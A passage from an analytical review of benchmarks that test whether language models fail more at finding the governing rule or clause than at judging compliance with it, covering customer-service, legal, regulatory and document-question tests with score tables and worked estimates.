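Jingbo Yang and colleagues take the results to mean that detecting violations is the main bottleneck. The two metrics can't quite show this, because neither measures retrieval alone. A model that flagged every turn would score 100% on violation detection and zero on guideline accuracy, and one that flagged nothing would score zero on violation detection. The gap between a model's two scores therefore partly reflects how readily it flags violations, and Kimi K2.5 seems to flag them more readily than GPT-4o.

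Conversation accuracy is the only metric that always requires both the right guideline and the right verdict, and it is far lower than the others. Much of that is arithmetic. In healthcare, GPT-5 scored 93% on compliant turns and 78% on violating ones, and an average conversation has about 12.5 of the former and 4.2 of the latter. If the errors were independent, it would get about

0.93^12.5 × 0.78^4.2 ≈ 0.14

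of the conversations entirely right, or fewer, since it must also name the guideline on violating turns. It actually got 28% right. Its errors evidently cluster in certain conversations. So the low scores don't show that the full judgment is especially hard, because any task with 17 chances to fail would produce something similar.

### When the wrong clause causes the wrong verdict

The researchers also reviewed GPT-5's mistakes by hand. By far the most common was matching a turn to the wrong guideline or workflow step, which accounted for 119 of the 208 errors on compliant turns (57%) and 180 of the 256 on violating turns (70%).

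Such a mistake can be harmless on compliant turns. In one conversation, the agent transferred a customer to a human and then said goodbye. GPT-5 correctly found no violation, but it lost the point because it named the guideline about transfers instead of the one that applied, which was about ending calls politely.

On violating turns, the same mistake leads to a wrong verdict. The agent does something that is wrong at this step but would be right at another, and GPT-5 matches the turn to the other step and finds no violation. If GPT-5 had picked the right guideline in all these cases and then judged them correctly, its violation detection would have risen from 78% to 93% in healthcare, from 84% to 98% in insurance and from 81% to about 91% for the airline. These figures are upper limits, since it would presumably still have misjudged some of the turns. Even so, most of its apparent weakness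 in judging was a failure to find the governing clause in a document it had been given.

The remaining errors are closer to boundary problems. On compliant turns, GPT-5 was often too strict. It marked agents down for paraphrasing where the guideline allowed it, or for moving to the next step without the customer's explicit agreement when no guideline required it. In one healthcare conversation, the guideline told the agent to promise a link through the customer's "selected contact channel", and the agent promised it through "this call channel". GPT-5 flagged a violation, although an earlier step had made the call the only channel. On violating turns, GPT-5 was too lenient. It accepted an agent continuing to talk when the guideline required a transfer, or missed that the agent had never asked for a document.

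Fine-tuning helped here as much as it did in POLIS-Bench. Jingbo Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,400 examples with reasoning written by GPT-5. Qwen3-8B's violation detection rose from 29% to 88%, and its conversation accuracy rose from 2% to 46%, compared with 35% for GPT-5. Overlap between training and test material is less of a worry than in POLIS-Bench, because all the training examples were about airlines and the model improved about as much on healthcare and insurance. But the same procedure produced all the conversations, so the model may have learned what planted violations tend to look like.

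### Judging after having to find the instruction

*TOD-ProcBench* (Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) separates finding from judging more clearly. It builds on customer-service conversations that people wrote for an earlier dataset. A language model turned the procedures behind these conversations into 55 documents of if-then instructions, with up to four levels of conditions. One document lets silver members return an item within six months, bronze members within 90 days and guests within 30 days. Bronze members and guests who miss the deadline can still return the item if they have the receipt or the original packaging.

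The test has three tasks:

1. Given a conversation that stops after the customer has spoken, the model picks the relevant instruction and predicts the agent's next action from a list of about 30.
2. Given the agent's reply as well, the model decides whether the reply follows the instructions or violates them. Half of the replies are violations, so chance level is 50%.
3. The model writes the agent's next reply itself, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet grades whether the reply is compliant.

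In one version of the second task, the prompt contains the relevant instruction. In the other, the model first has to work out which instruction the reply corresponds to, and then compares that instruction with the correct one. If the two agree, it calls the reply compliant. These are the scores for English conversations, in percent:

| Model | Finding the instruction | Judging, instruction given | Judging, instruction not given | Writing a compliant reply |
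|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.7 | 76.1 | 73.0 | 95.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V1 | 70.6 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.9 | 70.5 | 69.4 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.4 | 69.7 | 56.2 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.0 | 72.8 | 56.4 | 14.4 |

Four of the six models did better at finding the instruction than at judging compliance when given the instruction, though for two of them the gap was about two points or less. Correcting for chance makes the gap much larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 76% on judging is only about halfway from guessing to a perfect score, while guessing contributes little to its 83% on retrieval. After the correction, Gemma 3 also does better on retrieval. Llama 3.3 still does not, but its retrieval score rose from 25% to 66% when it could name two instructions instead of one, so its second choice was often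 the right one.

The gap is wider when models must also predict the next action in the same conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right instruction 83% of the time but got both the instruction and the next action right only 39% of the time. So when it found the right instruction, it chose the right action less than half the time. The reference answer is whatever the human agent did next, and another action would probably have been fine in some cases. Still, this is the clearest case in these tests of models that find a rule and then can't apply it.

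For all models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet V1, judging gets worse when they first have to produce the instruction. Ghazarian and colleagues attribute this to the extra step. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that a model which finds the right instruction then judges as well as it does with the instruction supplied, and that a model with the wrong instruction is right half of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this predicts

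0.827 × 0.761 + 0.173 × 0.5 ≈ 0.72,

and its actual score was 73%. The prediction for Llama 3.3 is 56%, which is also its actual score. The other predictions are off by between two and six points. The retrieval rates come from a larger set of conversations, so the match is only approximate, but the loss is about as large as errors in finding the instruction would lead one to expect.

In this version of the task, finding the right instruction can also lead a model to the wrong verdict. In one example, the document says that orders can take up to 7 days, but the agent tells the customer that they can take up to 11 business days. A model looking for the most relevant instruction might well return the one about 7 days. Because that matches the correct instruction perfectly, the model would call the reply compliant. To catch the violation, it would have to describe the 11-business-day rule that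 the agent seems to be following, rather than the rule in the document.

The scores for writing replies suggest that the stronger models are much better at complying than at judging compliance, but those scores depend on the grader. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 95% of its own replies, but it had been right on only 76% of the replies in the judgment task. If it graded both sets the same way, it must pass at least 95% of compliant replies, and its 76% average would then mean that it catches at most 57% of violations. A grader that misses so many violations can't establish that 95% of the replies were compliant. The lowest scores are also misleading, because some of the smaller models failed to answer in the required format.

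### Remembering a legal rule and applying it

*LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) divides legal reasoning into steps that American law students learn: spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying it to the facts and reaching a conclusion. Its 162 tasks also cover interpreting legal texts and analysing legal arguments.

The five recall tasks test memory. In one, the model has to list the four requirements for a class action with no text to look them up in. In the conclusion tasks, the prompt contains the rule and a set of facts, and the model only has to give the outcome. The application tasks use the same kinds of cases, but the model has to explain its answer. A person with legal training checked whether the explanation was free of errors ("correctness") and whether it drew relevant inferences from the facts ("analysis").

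| Model (2023) | Recalling the rule | Reaching the conclusion | Application: correctness | Application: analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.2 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.3 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 |
| Claude 1 | 57.7 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |

All three models did far better at reaching a conclusion than at recalling a rule. Guessing can't explain this, since some recall tasks also use yes/no questions. But the recall tasks, like the memorization questions in PolicyLLM, test knowledge rather than clause retrieval, so they have little bearing on whether finding a clause is easier than applying it. Guha and colleagues also limited the test to cases with a clear answer, which excludes many of the hardest boundary questions.

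The drop from conclusion to application is more relevant. GPT-3.5 lost about 20 points on correctness when it had to explain its answer, and GPT-4 lost 8. Some errors concerned thresholds. A US federal court can hear certain disputes only if the parties come from different states and the claim exceeds $75,000. The models sometimes stated that $50,000 was more than $75,000. In a case about a $34,000 claim between a woman from Nebraska and one from Washington, GPT-3.5 correctly concluded that the court had no jurisdiction because the amount was too small. But it also said the parties failed the other condition because they came from different states, which is what that condition requires.

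Knowing the law helps a model apply it, but recognizing which articles cover a set of facts is evidently a separate skill. *CLaw* (2025) tested ten models on Chinese statutes and on 254 cases. Models that recalled the statutes more accurately generally received higher ratings for their reasoning on the cases. Doubao-1.5-Pro, however, recalled statutes well but often failed to identify the articles a case called for, and it did worse than models that remembered less.

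### Current scores

LegalBench no longer distinguishes much between the best models, and Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, calls it "largely saturated". On Vals AI's LegalBench leaderboard of October 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 88.56%, Claude Fable 5.1 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon 88.30%. The twentieth model was only about three points behind the leader. These scores cover all kinds of tasks, so they don't measure judgment alone. On conclusions, the best models reach about 92%, hardly more than GPT-4's 90% in 2023. Their weakest area is the analysis of legal arguments, where the top score is 84%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) also uses nine LegalBench tasks, some on applying rules with several parts and others on classifying a single clause.

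Questions closer to a lawyer's work are still hard for language models. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, updated October 28, 2026, has 262 questions about US immigration law that experts wrote from the perspective of seven types of user, such as employers and university advisers. Claude Fable 5.1 came first among 25 models with 75.44%, about 13 points below its LegalBench score. Qwen 3.8 Max came fourth, although it was 49th on LegalBench.

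The two percentages measure different things. Most LegalBench tasks have one right answer from a fixed set. In Immigration Bench, the model writes free-text advice, and the score is the average share of items on an expert's checklist that the advice covers. A model can score 75% without giving a single complete answer. Claude Fable 5.1 covered every item on only 26.3% of the questions, which is about what one would expect if each checklist had five items and the model had an independent 75% chance of covering each.

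Vals AI found that every model was better at explaining the general rules than at applying them to the user's situation. This is the best evidence from current models that applying a rule is harder than stating it. Asking the user more questions earned the models credit for gathering facts but did not improve their legal guidance.

But much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the rules rather than from judging. The models met 64.0% of the checklist items on established law and only 7.3% of those on policies from 2025 and 2026. Even with web search, the best model met only 43.1% of the items on recent rules, so it either failed to find many of the rules or failed to use what it found.

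This table compares scores for finding and judging, using the same model for both wherever a test measures both. The dialogue CompliBench has two rows because which score is higher depends on the model.

| Benchmark and model | Retrieval score | Judgment score | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android CompliBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 | 0.40 | No: different measures, and no search in either task |
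| Dialogue CompliBench, GPT-5 | 92% | 81% | No: different turns, and the first score also requires the right verdict |
| Dialogue CompliBench, Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 94% | No: same reasons |
| TOD-ProcBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 76% | Partly: chance level is 50% for judgment and much lower for retrieval |
| LegalBench, GPT-4 (2023) | 59%, from memory | 90%, rule supplied | No: recall is not retrieval |
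| Immigration Bench, Claude Fable 5.1 | no separate task | 75% of checklist items | No: one score covers knowledge and application |

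## When the hard part is finding every clause that governs the case

A good objection to the claim that judging is harder than finding is that retrieval only seems easy because the tests measure the easy part of it. Most retrieval tests require finding one clause, usually one that resembles the question, whereas a verdict depends on all the governing clauses. If a system misses an exception, the wrong verdict that results from this retrieval failure looks like poor judgment.

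Suppose the encryption exception in the invented breach rule were at the back of the document and read "Section 4 does not apply to records kept in accordance with Annex C". If someone asks whether a company has to report a stolen database, a search by wording or topic will probably rank the exception low, because it doesn't mention theft, databases, reporting or even encryption. A model given only section 4 will decide every case as if encryption made no difference. In the six cases tabulated earlier, it would still get five verdicts right, and be wrong only about the company with 500 customers that reported after 73 hours and kept its key safe. A test that scores only verdicts would record five successes and one apparent failure of judgment, although the same clause was missing all six times.

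*CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) tests retrieval of passages like this in Danish and Polish law. One question is whose costs are reimbursed if a police officer fails to complete training through the officer's own fault. The passage with the answer refers only to "paragraph 4(1)", and the mention of training and fault is in that paragraph. The best system had a language model write a short explanation of each passage, then added it to the passage before searching. It placed the right passage among its first ten results for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. These figures exaggerate the problem in ordinary use, because the test excludes questions that a plain search could answer. Jalocha and Michelsen also found about a fifth of a random sample of questions to be faulty.

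### Search when one clause is enough

Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval sets the ceiling for many legal question-answering systems. They tested every combination of three search models and two language models on 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They worded the questions as differently as possible from the passages that answer them. With the search model Kanon 2 Embedder, the system found the marked passage for 86% of the questions and answered 94% correctly. With OpenAI's search model, it found the marked passage for 52% and answered 76.5% correctly. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2 as the language model lowered the average by only 1.6 points.

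These numbers allow a rough estimate of how well the models answer once they have the passage. Let a be the share of correct answers with the marked passage and b the share without it, and suppose that both are the same for the two search models. Then

0.86a + 0.14b = 0.94 and 0.52a + 0.48b = 0.765,

which gives a ≈ 1.01 and b ≈ 0.50. A share can't exceed 1, so the estimate is only approximate, but it suggests that the models almost always answered correctly when they had the passage. They also answered about half of the other questions correctly, presumably from other relevant passages or from memory.

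The contrast between 17.5 points and 1.6 points is less informative than it looks because the two language models are both strong, while the search models differ widely. Including a weak language model would have made the choice of language model matter more. Butler and Butler also work for Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2. The result doesn't show how systems perform when they need several passages, because each question was written to be answered by one.

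*ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025) tests retrieval alone, on contract clauses. Lawyers wrote 114 queries, such as "termination for convenience", and the dataset contains over 126,000 query-clause pairs, each rated for relevance from one to five stars. The intended user is a lawyer looking for an existing clause to adapt for a new contract, so a high rating means that a clause is a good model for drafting, not that it governs a case.

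The best system was good at finding clauses on the right subject but much worse at picking out the highest-rated ones. It used an embedding search (which ranks texts by closeness of meaning) to draw up a shortlist, and GPT-4o then scored each clause on it. The system reached 79.1% on NDCG@5, a measure that rewards placing the highest-rated clauses at the top of the first five results. Its precision was only 62.1% for clauses with at least four stars and 17.2% for clauses with five, even after an adjustment for queries that have few such clauses.

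Some failures were on queries that people find easy. Several systems scored zero on "as-is clause", although Wang and colleagues note that a simple keyword search would have been nearly perfect. When they expanded this query and one other into fuller descriptions, the results improved considerably.

The 17.2% is partly due to strict scoring. A clause counts as five-star only if at least two of its three raters gave it five stars and the third gave it four, and the raters disagreed significantly on 21% of ratings. The language models also date from 2024. But the task was easier than a real search because the researchers had already extracted the clauses from the contracts. ACORD rates each clause by itself, so if a clause begins "except as set forth in Sections 9 and 11(a)", a system can get full marks without fetching either section.

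### Following citations to a complete set

*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) tests whether a system finds all the governing clauses. Its benchmark, RegOps-Bench, has 231 questions on 12 documents about publicly funded research in South Korea. The documents range from statutes and decrees to a manual for practitioners, and contain 718 articles. Korean legislation cites other rules in fixed phrases, so a program could extract the links between articles without a language model. For example, when a statute says "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree", the program links it to the decree.

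A set of clauses is closed when no rule that it depends on is missing. In principle, one could start with the most relevant article, add every rule it cites, then every rule those cite, and stop when nothing new turns up. In practice this could return far too much, since citations connect 654 articles and provisions from all 12 documents into a single network. Ju and Lee instead define the complete set for each question with four rules:

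1. Start with the document that controls the subject, such as the standards on how institutions may spend research money.
2. Add the parallel articles for other types of institution, and any provisions that an article incorporates by reference.
3. If the question turns on an exception, add the article on prior approval.
4. If the question involves a sanction, add the articles on settling accounts and on disallowed spending.

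In one question, an institution asks how large a performance bonus it may pay out of its overheads. Article 43 caps the bonus at 10% of a government-funded institute's total overheads for the year, and Articles 51 and 59 extend this cap to universities and other non-profits. For companies, Article 69 caps it at 10% of the overheads of the project concerned. The question doesn't specify the type of institution, so a complete answer needs all four articles. A company given only Article 43 would calculate its cap from the wrong total.

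These rules produce the reference answers. The search method that Ju and Lee propose, RefWalk, is more limited and follows citations for only one step:

1. A language model extracts the topic of the question and its conditions, such as who is acting, when, and how much money is involved.
2. The program writes three versions of the query: the original question, the topic and conditions without the question, and a combination of both.
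3. An embedding search with the combined version finds 50 candidates, and the program adds articles that are one citation away from up to ten of them.
4. A second model scores each candidate against all three versions. The candidate's final rank depends on its best result, so an exception that matches only one version can still rank highly.

A further step makes the language model attach each claim in its answer to a specific article.

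This table shows how often the first ten results contained every article in the reference set.

| Level | What the question involves | Articles needed, on average | Embedding search | RefWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | a simple lookup | 1.3 | 85% | 90% |
| L2 | a condition or a second article | 2.2 | 48% | 59% |
| L3 | several articles or documents | 5.7 | 13% | 20% |
| L4 | a condition combined with, for example, a second document or a sanction | 6.1 | 5% | 11% |

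Over all levels, RefWalk found the complete set of articles for 106 questions (45.9%), compared with 90 (39.0%) for an embedding search whose results a second model had reordered. Following citations helps, but RefWalk still misses at least one article on nine out of ten L4 questions. One reason may be that citation chains at the two highest levels average about three steps.

The difficulty depends on how the law is organised. Ju and Lee also tried 100 questions on HIPAA, the US health privacy rules, which they describe as having a flat structure. The reordered embedding search already had a recall of 94% on these questions, and RefWalk reached 99%.

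Two findings suggest that RegOps-Bench makes complete retrieval look harder than it usually is. Four practitioners checked 47 of the questions written by a language model, and for 12 of them at least two reviewers thought the reference set contained unnecessary articles. A system that leaves out an unnecessary article still fails the test. The 56 questions taken from a public agency's FAQ also need fewer articles, an average of 2.2 compared with 4.1 for the generated questions.

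Ju and Lee tried to vary a question's intent separately from its structural complexity, so that a failure could be traced to one or the other. Intent is what the question asks for, such as a single rule or an exception, and complexity depends mainly on the set of articles needed. The two are not fully separated in the questions, because all 26 that pair a rule with an exception are at L2, no single-rule question is at L4, and those with several conditions are all at L3 or L4. If a system does badly on L4, it is hard to tell whether the number of articles or the kind of question is the cause.

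The same paper provides the strongest evidence against blaming retrieval. Ju and Lee gave Qwen3.6-35B exactly the articles in the reference set. Its claims scored an F1 of 44.9 against the reference claims, only slightly better than the 41.1 it got with RefWalk's results. Some of the gap to a perfect score may come from correct claims that the reference lacks, and the model ran without its thinking mode. In RuleArena, models overlook many relevant rules even when the whole rulebook is in the prompt, so better search would not always fix missing rules either.

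### News articles and scanned pages

Two studies from October 2026 try to separate errors in finding text from errors in reading it. Both use questions about documents rather than compliance verdicts, so they provide only indirect evidence about the objection.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) used questions about news stories, each requiring two to four facts from different articles. The top ten search results contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of 2,255 questions. They contained all the needed facts for only 19% of the questions, and for 8% of those that required an inference. Counting any relevant passage as a success would thus give a success rate more than four times as high as requiring the complete set.

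Several models then attempted 50 of the questions. GPT-5 answered 60% correctly from the top ten search results and 86% when it received all the relevant articles plus 20 irrelevant ones. The 26-point gap is not a clean measure of retrieval, because the search had to cover 609 articles while the other condition involved only a few dozen. When GPT-5 received the top 200 results, which contained every needed fact for 90% of the questions, it answered only 76% correctly.

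The models also had to cite the lines that supported each answer. A joint score counts an answer only if it is correct and the model cited every needed line. With all the relevant articles in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 86% on answers alone but 28% on the joint score. This seems to conflict with the paper's title, since nothing was missing from the prompt. GPT-5 either answered without using all the facts or used them without citing them.

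The joint scores can't be used to measure how much retrieval contributes. Given only the top four search results, GPT-5 had a joint score of 34%, even though those results contained all the needed facts for just 14% of the questions. The scoring ignores facts that the search failed to return, so a model can get full marks for evidence while missing half the facts the question requires.

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of error better. The researchers had people write 15,000 questions about charts, tables and other content in PDF files and mark the pages that contain the evidence (the gold pages). They tested nine models on 1,452 of these questions, once with only the gold pages and once with the three pages a search ranked highest. They compared the two scores separately for questions where the search had found all the gold pages and questions where it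 had missed at least one. This analysis leaves out the chart questions, whose documents have only one page.

When the search found every gold page, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the gold pages alone, but they scored 35 to 39 points lower when it missed at least one. The search missed a gold page on only 153 of the 1,039 questions (15%). When the two groups are weighted by size, these misses account for roughly 60% to 80% of the points these models lost by relying on search. Sourati and colleagues put the share at 63% for GPT-5.4.

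The Gemini 2.5 models lost 20 to 26 points even when the search had found every gold page. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The loss disappeared on the single-page chart questions, so the extra pages seem to have caused it. The newest models in the test evidently handle a few irrelevant pages much better than these 2025 models.

Models still made many errors with perfect retrieval. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, scored 81.7% with the gold pages and 74.9% with search. It therefore lost 18 points even with the right pages, and only another 7 because of the search. Part of the 18 points came from misreading images of tables, which is neither a retrieval problem nor a judgment problem in the sense used here. On tables from financial reports, GPT-5.4 improved from 27.7% to 68.5% when it received a typed copy of the tables along with the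 gold pages.

A missing clause may also do more harm in a compliance case than a missing page does in these tests, because a model is less likely to notice it. In another experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, models declared 24% to 40% of answerable questions about research papers unanswerable when given three retrieved paragraphs, compared with 13% to 18% when given the full papers. The models could often tell that something was missing, but a rule without its exception reads like a complete rule and gives no sign of the gap.

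### What happens when search improves

If retrieval caused most of the wrong answers, better retrieval should remove most of them. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, tested this on 1,000 general-knowledge questions that need several linked facts. They point out that a passage can be missing because the search tool failed to find it or because the model never searched for it. To study the second cause, they kept the search tool and the model (GPT-4o-mini) the same and added a checklist of sub-questions the model had not yet answered.

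Wrong answers classed as lacking evidence fell from 382 to 234, so the search tool could evidently have found many of the missing passages. But total wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533, and the model more often gave up or settled a sub-question too early. The drop in missing-evidence errors also partly reflects how Wei and colleagues sorted the errors. If the model ticked off a sub-question before it had the evidence, they counted a reasoning error, even though a passage was still missing. The system without a checklist had nothing to tick off, so they usually counted the same mistake as missing evidence.

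So the share of wrong answers where evidence was missing is a poor guide to how many answers better retrieval would correct. A more direct measure is how much of the shortfall from a perfect score disappears when the model receives all the evidence.

| Test and model | Score with search | Score with complete evidence | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegOps-Bench, Qwen3.6-35B | 41.1 | 44.9 | 6% |
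| VELD-QA, Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.9 | 81.7 | 27% |
| News questions, GPT-5 | 60 | 86 | 65% |

The 65% is probably too high because the two conditions had different numbers of articles, and the 6% may be too low because the reference claims are narrow. In the call-centre conversations described earlier, GPT-5 also started from the wrong guideline for most of the violations it missed. The hidden share of retrieval failures can therefore range from negligible to more than half, depending on how scattered the rules are and how well the model reads them. Retrieval failures can't explain the gap in POLIS-Bench, which supplied the relevant text with each question.

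Experiments that supply all the needed text remove the problem but don't show how often it occurs in a working system. To find out, a test would have to run each case three times:

1. with the clauses that the search returned,
2. with the same clauses plus any governing clause that the search missed,
3. with only the governing clauses.

If the verdict is wrong in the first run and right in the second, the cause was a missing clause. If it becomes right only in the third, the irrelevant clauses distracted the model. If it is wrong in all three runs, the model misjudged the case or the reference answer is wrong. VELD-QA comes close to this design with the first and third runs, but none of these tests applies all three to compliance verdicts.

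The choice of cases matters as much as the runs, because the failure would show only in cases where the missing clause changes the answer. Experts would also have to mark the governing clauses and no others. If they marked extra clauses, a system that correctly left those out would appear to have missed something.

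## Correct verdicts with missing grounds

Zhao and colleagues' RGDT-Bench supplies every rule and fact that a case needs, so failed retrieval can't explain a model's errors. They checked the reasoning behind each verdict as well as the verdict itself. Across six models, an average of 40% of the correct verdicts had incomplete grounds.

### Where the cases come from

RGDT-Bench takes its cases from four older datasets. The policy cases come from *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021), for which people in the UK wrote questions about government web pages. In one question, a widow asks whether she can get help with the cost of her husband's funeral. The answer is yes if she is arranging the funeral in the UK, but it may be no if another close relative is in work. The best model at the time got 64.9% of the yes/no questions right, while always answering "yes" would have scored 62.2%.

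The contract cases come from *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), which pairs 607 non-disclosure agreements with 17 fixed statements, such as that some obligations survive the end of the agreement. A model has to decide whether each contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, and mark the passages that show this. One experiment left out the statements a contract didn't mention and gave a small language model exactly the right passages. Its accuracy was 90.8%, hardly better than the 89.9% it reached when it had to find the passages itself, although it got better at recognizing contradictions.

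Exceptions made these contracts much harder to judge. Accuracy on the less common verdict fell from 77% to 40% when the deciding passage contained an exception that reversed the general rule, and from 72% to zero when the exception was elsewhere in the contract. The two lower figures come from only a handful of cases.

For the regulation cases, Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018) collected 948 short rule texts in *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* and had annotators write questions that leave out a needed fact. In one example, someone working in Canada asks whether to carry on paying UK National Insurance, but doesn't mention how long they have been abroad. Under the rule, people working for an employer outside the European Economic Area carry on paying only for the first 52 weeks. The fourth source is *RULEARENA* by Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2025),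 whose basketball cases involve judging whether a trade or signing complies with the league's rules.

### The same case in three settings

Zhao and colleagues selected 452 cases and presented them in up to three settings:

1. Matched evidence: the prompt contains only the facts and rules that bear on the case.
2. Hard negatives: the prompt also contains similar passages that don't affect the verdict. In the basketball cases, these are rules about the same kind of transaction that either don't apply or that the team has already satisfied.
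3. Document context: the prompt contains a longer excerpt from the contract or rule manual, in its original order.

The contract and basketball cases appear in all three settings, while the policy and regulation cases appear only in the first, which makes 904 prompts. Six models with downloadable weights each answered every prompt 16 times, giving 86,784 responses. The main results come from the responses to 90 test cases. About 15,600 of the other responses were used to train and tune a scorer.

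Adding hard negatives barely changed the share of responses with complete grounds, which rose by an average of 1.0 point on the same cases. With document context, the share was 6.7 points lower than with matched evidence, and it fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The largest drop was 13.8 points, for gpt-oss-20B on the basketball cases. Length may not be the cause, because document context also changes where the relevant passages are and how densely they are packed. These figures include wrong verdicts as well as correct ones, so lower accuracy may explain some of the drop.

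### Five checks on the stated grounds

For each case, the benchmark records what a complete answer has to establish. Every response then goes through five checks:

- Rule use: each finding relies on the rule that governs it.
- Condition: the response makes a finding on every required condition, and each finding is correct. If the facts leave a condition open, the response has to recognize that.
- Evidence: the supplied material supports each finding. Citing a passage is not enough.
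- Aggregation: the response combines all the required findings in the way the rules prescribe, and the result agrees with its verdict.
- Outcome: the verdict matches the reference answer.

The grounds are complete only if the response passes all five. The main measure is the share of correct verdicts that fail at least one of the other four:

gap = correct verdicts with incomplete grounds / all correct verdicts.

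The two answers described earlier both correctly reject a claim. The first relies on a missed deadline, which a waiver had excused. It passes the outcome check, but it fails the condition check because it makes no finding on the waiver or the coverage, and it fails the aggregation check because it uses neither in its reasoning. The second answer addresses both the waiver and the coverage. If the contract had covered the claim, the first answer's reasoning would still have led to a rejection, which would have been wrong.

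A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, extracted the findings from each response without seeing the reference grounds. An ordinary program then compared the findings with those grounds. Three legal professionals reviewed 720 of the responses and agreed with the automatic labels on 87% of them. A response with a wrong verdict fails automatically, so all 93 disagreements concerned responses with correct verdicts, where agreement was 84%. Using the legal professionals' labels changed the gap by less than two points on every task, because the disagreements largely cancelled out.

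The checks apply to a model's written reasoning, since its final answer contained only the verdict. A model that had to justify its verdict to a reader might state more of its grounds. The checks also can't show that the stated grounds produced the verdict, and some verdicts stay the same even when researchers delete the rule.

### How large the gap is

The last column of this table leaves out the aggregation check. All figures are percentages.

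| Model | Correct verdicts | Correct with complete grounds | Gap | Gap without aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9 | 10.7 | 76.7 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1 | 26.1 | 48.8 | 46.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4 | 47.9 | 36.7 | 32.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7 | 56.3 | 28.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8 | 63.5 | 25.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7 | 66.6 | 24.8 | 17.5 |
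| Mean | 69.4 | 45.2 | 40.2 | 35.7 |

The two DeepSeek models raise the mean gap considerably, and without them it is 29%. The possible verdicts are equally common within each task, so guessing would be right about 40% of the time overall, and the smaller DeepSeek model did little better. Many of its correct verdicts must have been lucky, and a lucky verdict will rarely have complete grounds. None of the six models is among the strongest current ones, whose gap could be smaller. But Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B have almost the same gap even though the larger model gets more verdicts right, so better accuracy doesn't always bring more complete grounds.

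If incomplete grounds came mainly from having many conditions to keep track of, the gap should be largest on the tasks with the most conditions. In the sample that the experts reviewed, it was not:

| Task | Findings that a complete answer needs | Gap by the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | one overall judgment | 42% |
| Basketball | one overall judgment on compliance | 37% |
| Regulation | one to seven conditions | 33% |
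| Contract | two to six conditions | 29% |

The tasks differ in other ways too, so this doesn't rule out an effect of the number of conditions, but much of the gap arises even when there is only one judgment to support.

### Incomplete is not the same as wrong

If one failed condition settles a case, an argument can be valid without discussing the others. This is the obvious objection to marking such answers incomplete. Zhao and colleagues give an example from a contract case with three conditions, about returning or destroying information, copying it and retaining it. The model correctly found that the first condition held, the second was open, and the contract contradicted the third. It then reached the correct negative verdict from the third finding alone, which was enough under the rule given in the prompt. The response still counts as incomplete because its final step didn't mention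 the other two findings.

The paper acknowledges that its standard is stricter than a valid proof requires, but reports that removing the aggregation check lowers the mean gap only from 40.2% to 35.7%. This only partly answers the objection, because the condition check also requires a finding on every condition, so a response that mentioned only the contradicted condition would still fail.

Among the 4,187 correct verdicts with incomplete grounds in the test set, 391 responses left out a required condition and 1,237 made a wrong finding on one. So about 30% of the incomplete responses contain an error that brevity can't explain. Applying this share to the mean gap of 40% suggests that roughly one correct verdict in eight came with a wrong finding.

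Rule use accounts for the largest share of the failures, at 36%, followed by evidence (25%), aggregation (23%) and conditions (15%). A response that failed several checks is divided equally among them in these shares. Of the incomplete responses, 36% failed at least two checks, and 32% failed only the rule-use check. The latter made the right findings and had evidence for them, but didn't connect them to the required rule. That connection matters to an auditor who has to trace a decision, but its absence is weak evidence that the model misjudged the case.

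The models might also have left things out because the original prompt told them to cite the rules and evidence they used but didn't require them to cover every condition. Zhao and colleagues ran the test cases again with an explicit instruction to assess every condition and every applicable rule, including conditions that no longer affect the verdict. One version let the models write freely and the other gave them fields to fill in. The gap, originally 40.1%, fell by 2.0 points when the models wrote freely and by 1.3 points when they filled in fields. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, it rose by more than two points in both versions. Accuracy did not change significantly.

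If the gap were mostly a matter of style, such an instruction should have closed more of it. The result is weakened, though, because the prompts also kept the original instruction not to cite anything the models did not use. A model could reasonably take that as permission to skip a rule that made no difference to the verdict.

### Can another model spot the missing grounds?

Zhao and colleagues had 18 existing evaluators score the responses. Fifteen were LLM judges, and three were reward models, which are trained to give an answer a single score. The LLM judges received detailed instructions on all five checks, but none of the 18 evaluators saw the reference grounds.

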